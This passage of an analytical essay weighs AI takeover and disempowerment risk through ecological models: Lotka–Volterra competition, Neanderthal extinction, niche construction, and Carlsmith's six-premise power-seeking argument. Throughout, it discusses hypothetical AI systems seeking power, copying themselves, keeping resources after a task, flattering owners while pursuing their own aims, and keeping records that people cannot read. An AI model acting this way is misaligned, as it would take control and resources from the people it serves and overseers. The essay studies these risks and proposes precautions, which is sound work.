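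"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on current science to estimate a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the lack of evidence for aliens into account raises these figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Milky Way and between 39 and 85 per cent for the universe. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference. The highest figures come from the lack of any sign that aliens have settled our part of the galaxy. These figures assume that civilisations would settle it if they could, so they cannot help to show whether intelligence expands.

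These results depend heavily on the range assumed for how often life arises, and nobody knows which range is right. Sandberg and colleagues treat the rate as uncertain by some 200 powers of ten, which critics consider far too much. If life instead arises on somewhere between 1 and 100 per cent of suitable planets, and a few other factors are slightly more favourable, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way falls to about 6 per cent.

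Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar conclusion without estimating each factor. They imagine the galaxy as a set of places that civilisations can occupy. If r is the rate at which civilisations appear in empty places divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the share of places occupied settles at

F = r/(1 + r)

The share of places occupied rises from 10 to 90 per cent as r, the ratio of the rate at which civilisations appear to the rate at which they die out, rises from 1/9 to 9. If r is equally likely to fall within any of 20 powers of ten, the chance that it lies in that range is only about one in ten, so the galaxy is probably either nearly full or nearly empty. Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full galaxy because we see no aliens and because the earth itself had no technology, or even multicellular life, for most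 of its history. But we cannot tell from the formula whether civilisations rarely appear or quickly die out.

Sandberg and colleagues think the most likely reason we see no aliens is that life is rare, because the origin of life is the factor they are least sure about. They conclude that the absence of visible aliens is very weak evidence about whether interstellar travel is possible. However, Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) raises the possibility that the chance of an intelligent species travelling to other stars is as tiny as the chance of life beginning. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if one of the later steps were as uncertain as the origin of life.

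### How far the empty sky favours one view

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced civilisations always expand visibly, and that any other civilisation in the Milky Way would have had time to reach us. If they do always expand, the sky is empty only if we are alone in the galaxy, which Sandberg and colleagues make 52 per cent likely. If civilisations never expand, the sky looks empty either way. After looking at the sky, the person should lower the 50 per cent to

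(0.5 × 0.52) / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.34

With the critics' 6 per cent chance that we are alone, the answer would be about 0.06. The absence of visible alien expansion is therefore strong evidence against expansion if life is common, but weak evidence if life may be very rare. In either case, the evidence is weaker if expansion can be hard to detect or has only recently begun.

The absence of visible alien expansion is even less help in deciding whether the drive to expand comes from intelligence or from selection. Any evolved aliens would be products of selection, so both views predict that they would tend to expand, and both fit the absence only if aliens are rare, distant or hard to see. The niche view fits it more easily, but we would also see no expansion if no other intelligent life had evolved, in which case the absence would not test any of these views.

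## The risk that remains if intelligence is tied to niches

Even if the niche view is right and no AI system could do well everywhere, a specialised system could still be dangerous to people who share its niche, as a polar bear is to seals. Companies are designing AI to do human work, in human institutions, with land and electricity that people also use, rather than for places where people don't live, such as the sea floor.

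Some of this competition is already visible. Hundreds of data centres are being built on American farmland, shrubland and forest, and thousands more are on the way, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) describes a meeting in the village of Murdock, Nebraska, where conservative farmers and environmentalists both opposed rapid construction. They were worried about farmland, water and electricity bills.

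### Two populations, one set of resources

Ecologists often use the Lotka–Volterra model to work out when competitors can live side by side. For two populations of sizes x₁ and x₂, it says:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ × (1 − (x₁ + α₁₂x₂)/K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂ × (1 − (x₂ + α₂₁x₁)/K₂)

Here dx₁/dt is the rate at which the first population grows or shrinks, and r₁ is its growth rate per member when it has plenty of room. K₁ is its capacity, the largest number its surroundings could support without the second population. The overlap, α₁₂, measures how much each member of the second population crowds the first, compared with one of the first population's own members. An overlap of 0.5 means that two members of the second population use as much of what the first needs as one of its own members does. The symbols in the second line mean the same for the second population.

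Suppose both capacities are 100 and both overlaps are 0.5. The populations stop changing when

x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 100 and x₂ + 0.5x₁ = 100

which happens when each is at about 67. Both are smaller than they would be alone, but neither dies out.

Suppose the second population finds a way to support 300 members, and the overlap stays the same. At 300, it crowds the first as much as 0.5 × 300 = 150 extra members would, but the first has room for only 100, so it dies out. The first would survive only if the second population's overlap with it were below 100/300, or one third. If both overlaps were 0.2, the two populations would settle at about 42 and 292.

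In these examples, the second population displaces the first by supporting more members in the niche they already share, and the growth rates affect only how long this takes. The second population doesn't have to become hostile or learn to live anywhere new, so an AI population could displace people without being any more general than the niche view allows.

The two populations could avoid this by needing different things. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with Anthropic's Claude, compares the boundary between them to a treeline. Trees usually shade out grass, but grass can grow higher up a mountain than trees can. A solar panel in space constantly receives 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best places on earth average about 200. Bardi therefore expects AI systems to move mostly into space and leave people the cloudier and colder regions. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent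 of ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people.

This would work only if the machines in space took very little from the earth. In a world with room for 100 people, 10,000 machines with an average overlap of 0.02 would crowd people as much as 200 extra people would. Bardi himself expects AI systems to mine most of the minerals that people have left. People would also have to survive the period before the move, when the machines would still need the earth's sunniest land.

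### The disappearance of other human species

About 50,000 years ago, modern humans shared the planet with at least four other human species, including the Neanderthals, but only modern humans are left. The Neanderthals had lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, as modern humans spread into the region.

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combines archaeological finds with simulations of the ancient climate to work out where Neanderthals and modern humans could live. It finds that the two used similar niches and attributes the Neanderthals' extinction to competition. However, two species can have similar niches without either driving out the other.

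Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that Neanderthal populations were already so small that inbreeding, chance and the difficulties of life in small groups, such as finding a mate, could have driven them extinct. This could have happened even if Neanderthals had been as clever as modern humans and had never competed with them. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* likewise treats demography as the main cause of their extinction.

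Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In their model, chance determines which species gains ground. But modern humans kept arriving from Africa, so they could recover from random losses, while no migrants replenished the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* suggests that repeated small waves of immigrants could have diluted the Neanderthals' genes by interbreeding with them. According to the same paper, the reasons for the extinction remain unclear.

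The Neanderthals are therefore poor evidence that a cleverer species always drives out its rivals. But if Kolodny and Feldman are right, one population can completely replace another without being better than it, as long as new members keep arriving. AI companies could add new AI systems much faster than modern humans migrated out of Africa.

### Where the comparison with species fails

Unlike Neanderthals, who couldn't control how many modern humans arrived, people can decide how many AI systems to run. Officials in Cass County, which includes Murdock, recently paused data centre approvals for 12 months, which might freeze an energy company's plans for more than 1,300 acres. People also own the AI systems, so a farmer who loses land to a data centre today loses it to a company whose profits go to other people.

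*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar point about the argument that AI could do to humans what humans did to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people control much of how they build AI.

This protection lasts only as long as AI systems need people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models AI systems that share software and can therefore all fail at once. People then choose which ones to restore. Helping people leaves a system with fewer resources for copying itself, but makes people more likely to restore it. If AI systems can't recover without people, they can't drive the human population to zero, because as people became scarcer, fewer systems would recover from failures and the harm they did would shrink.

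If AI systems can repair themselves and multiply faster than people, this no longer holds. In simplified form, the human population in the model grows at the rate

g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × h)

where g is its growth rate without AI, E is how strongly AI affects people, f is the share of AI activity that helps them, b is the benefit of that activity and h is the harm done by the rest. Let g be 0.2 and let E, b and h all be 1. Growth is then zero when f is 0.4. If competition between AI systems favours an f of 0.3, they still do a good deal to help people, but the human growth rate is −0.2 and the population dies out.

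The model assumes that AI activity harms people when it doesn't help them, so it can't show how likely such harm is. It does show that some helpfulness may survive competition but not be enough.

### How an organism can change its niche

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change how selection acts on them. Beavers do it by building dams. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) gives the example of a termite mound, which grows along with its colony but can affect the ground around it for thousands of years.

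Data centres don't quite fit this definition because people build them, much as farmers build barns for cows. But a species can thrive in surroundings that another species creates. Farmers cleared land for cows, and livestock now far outweigh wild land mammals, though cows control nothing. Who builds the data centres therefore matters more for who is in control than for how much land AI ends up using.

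*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI agents are already niche constructors. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, changes software in ways that open new possibilities for its later work. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that text written by language models becomes training data for later ones. This can make the later models worse and less varied, so AI systems don't always change their surroundings in ways that suit them.

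An automated firm might let AI agents keep its records in a form that other agents can read instantly but people can hardly read at all. Each change like this would save money and make the next human employee a little less useful. After some years, the owners might still have the right to put people back in charge but have nobody who could do the job.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen to a whole society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work and take part. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms no longer need employees. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, and culture made by machines may drift towards ideas that are bad for people. Each loss makes the others harder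 to reverse, since people without wages have less money to campaign with. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. The paper concludes that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

Even if intelligence is tied to niches, a different specialized AI could replace people in each job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, society could move in a direction few people want, even with a person on every team.

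The most common objection is that people own the machines. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax them heavily, and competition from new copies might push wages down to the cost of running the systems. The essay concludes that power would probably end up with a few people. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The few dozen people running the leading countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement.

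The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised the question of ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thinks competition would still create a race to the bottom, even if everyone's AI were perfectly aligned with its owner. But an owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible and still keep the profits, so the critics seem right that a few people would probably remain powerful. That wouldn't help most people, who own little capital and would have lost their say either way.

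*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also describes how even owners might lose out. People might prefer AI systems that flatter them, and come to accept those systems spending resources on their own aims. Owners who objected would use AI less and fall behind. If objectors and other owners started with equal wealth, and the objectors' wealth grew by 3 per cent a year while the others' grew by 5 per cent, the objectors' share would fall from half to about 28 per cent after 50 years.

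In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also protest, organise and change laws, as they did in Nebraska. However, a company that can't build in one county may build in the next. Jedlička also warns that fear of AI could cause upheaval before AI itself does, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

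### Which premises each view disputes

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that do seek power. These systems make plans to reach their objectives, understand how power over people would help, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5 per cent. A year later, he put it at more than 10 per cent.

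Each of the six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 60 per cent chance, for example, the chance of all six would be

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

or about 5 per cent. An objection that halved the probability of one premise would halve the total but leave the rest of the argument standing.

| Premise | Expansion view | Niche view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
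| 1. People will be able to build such systems by 2070 | Accepts | Doubts that one system could have all the skills | Accepts |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3. Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Accepts | Leaves open | Disputes |
| 4. Some systems will seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion) | Accepts | Leaves open | Disputes, unless AI escapes human selection |
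| 5. Nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power | Accepts | Disputes | Leaves open |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | Accepts | Leaves open | Leaves open |

The niche view's objections are weaker than they look, because the first premise is only about tasks that bring power and the fifth is only about places where people live. For example, an AI system could take over New York even if it could never survive on Venus.

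The selection view is a stronger objection, because a system with no desire for power wouldn't seek it even where it could. But people could still gradually lose power to such systems, so some risk remains even if the third and fourth premises are false.

The last premise depends on what "disempowerment" means. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings and argues that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of catastrophe. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems taking power from people, but doesn't assume that people should always keep it.

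### What each view recommends

If the expansion view is right, developers should watch for agents that keep resources after finishing a job, starting before they give those agents access to money or many computers. They should also learn how to build agents that care about the people they might harm, and not build very capable agents until they know how.

If intelligence is tied to niches, the amount of land, electricity and paid work AI takes from people matters more. Governments could limit this, much as they limit fishing. In the earlier example, the second population could reach 300, but a law that held it at 120 would leave room for 40 of the first. Governments could also monitor how much of the work of repairing power stations and making chips still needs people, and tax AI profits so that people without capital keep some influence.

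Supporters of the selection view would watch who decides which systems get copied and look for agents that copy themselves. They would fund careful checks before each release and favour designs like those Drexler describes, which people can start for one task and then stop.

These precautions can conflict. Moving data centres into deserts or orbit would leave more farmland for people, but repair crews would find the centres harder to reach. The owners would then have a reason to build self-repairing machines, which would make AI less dependent on people.
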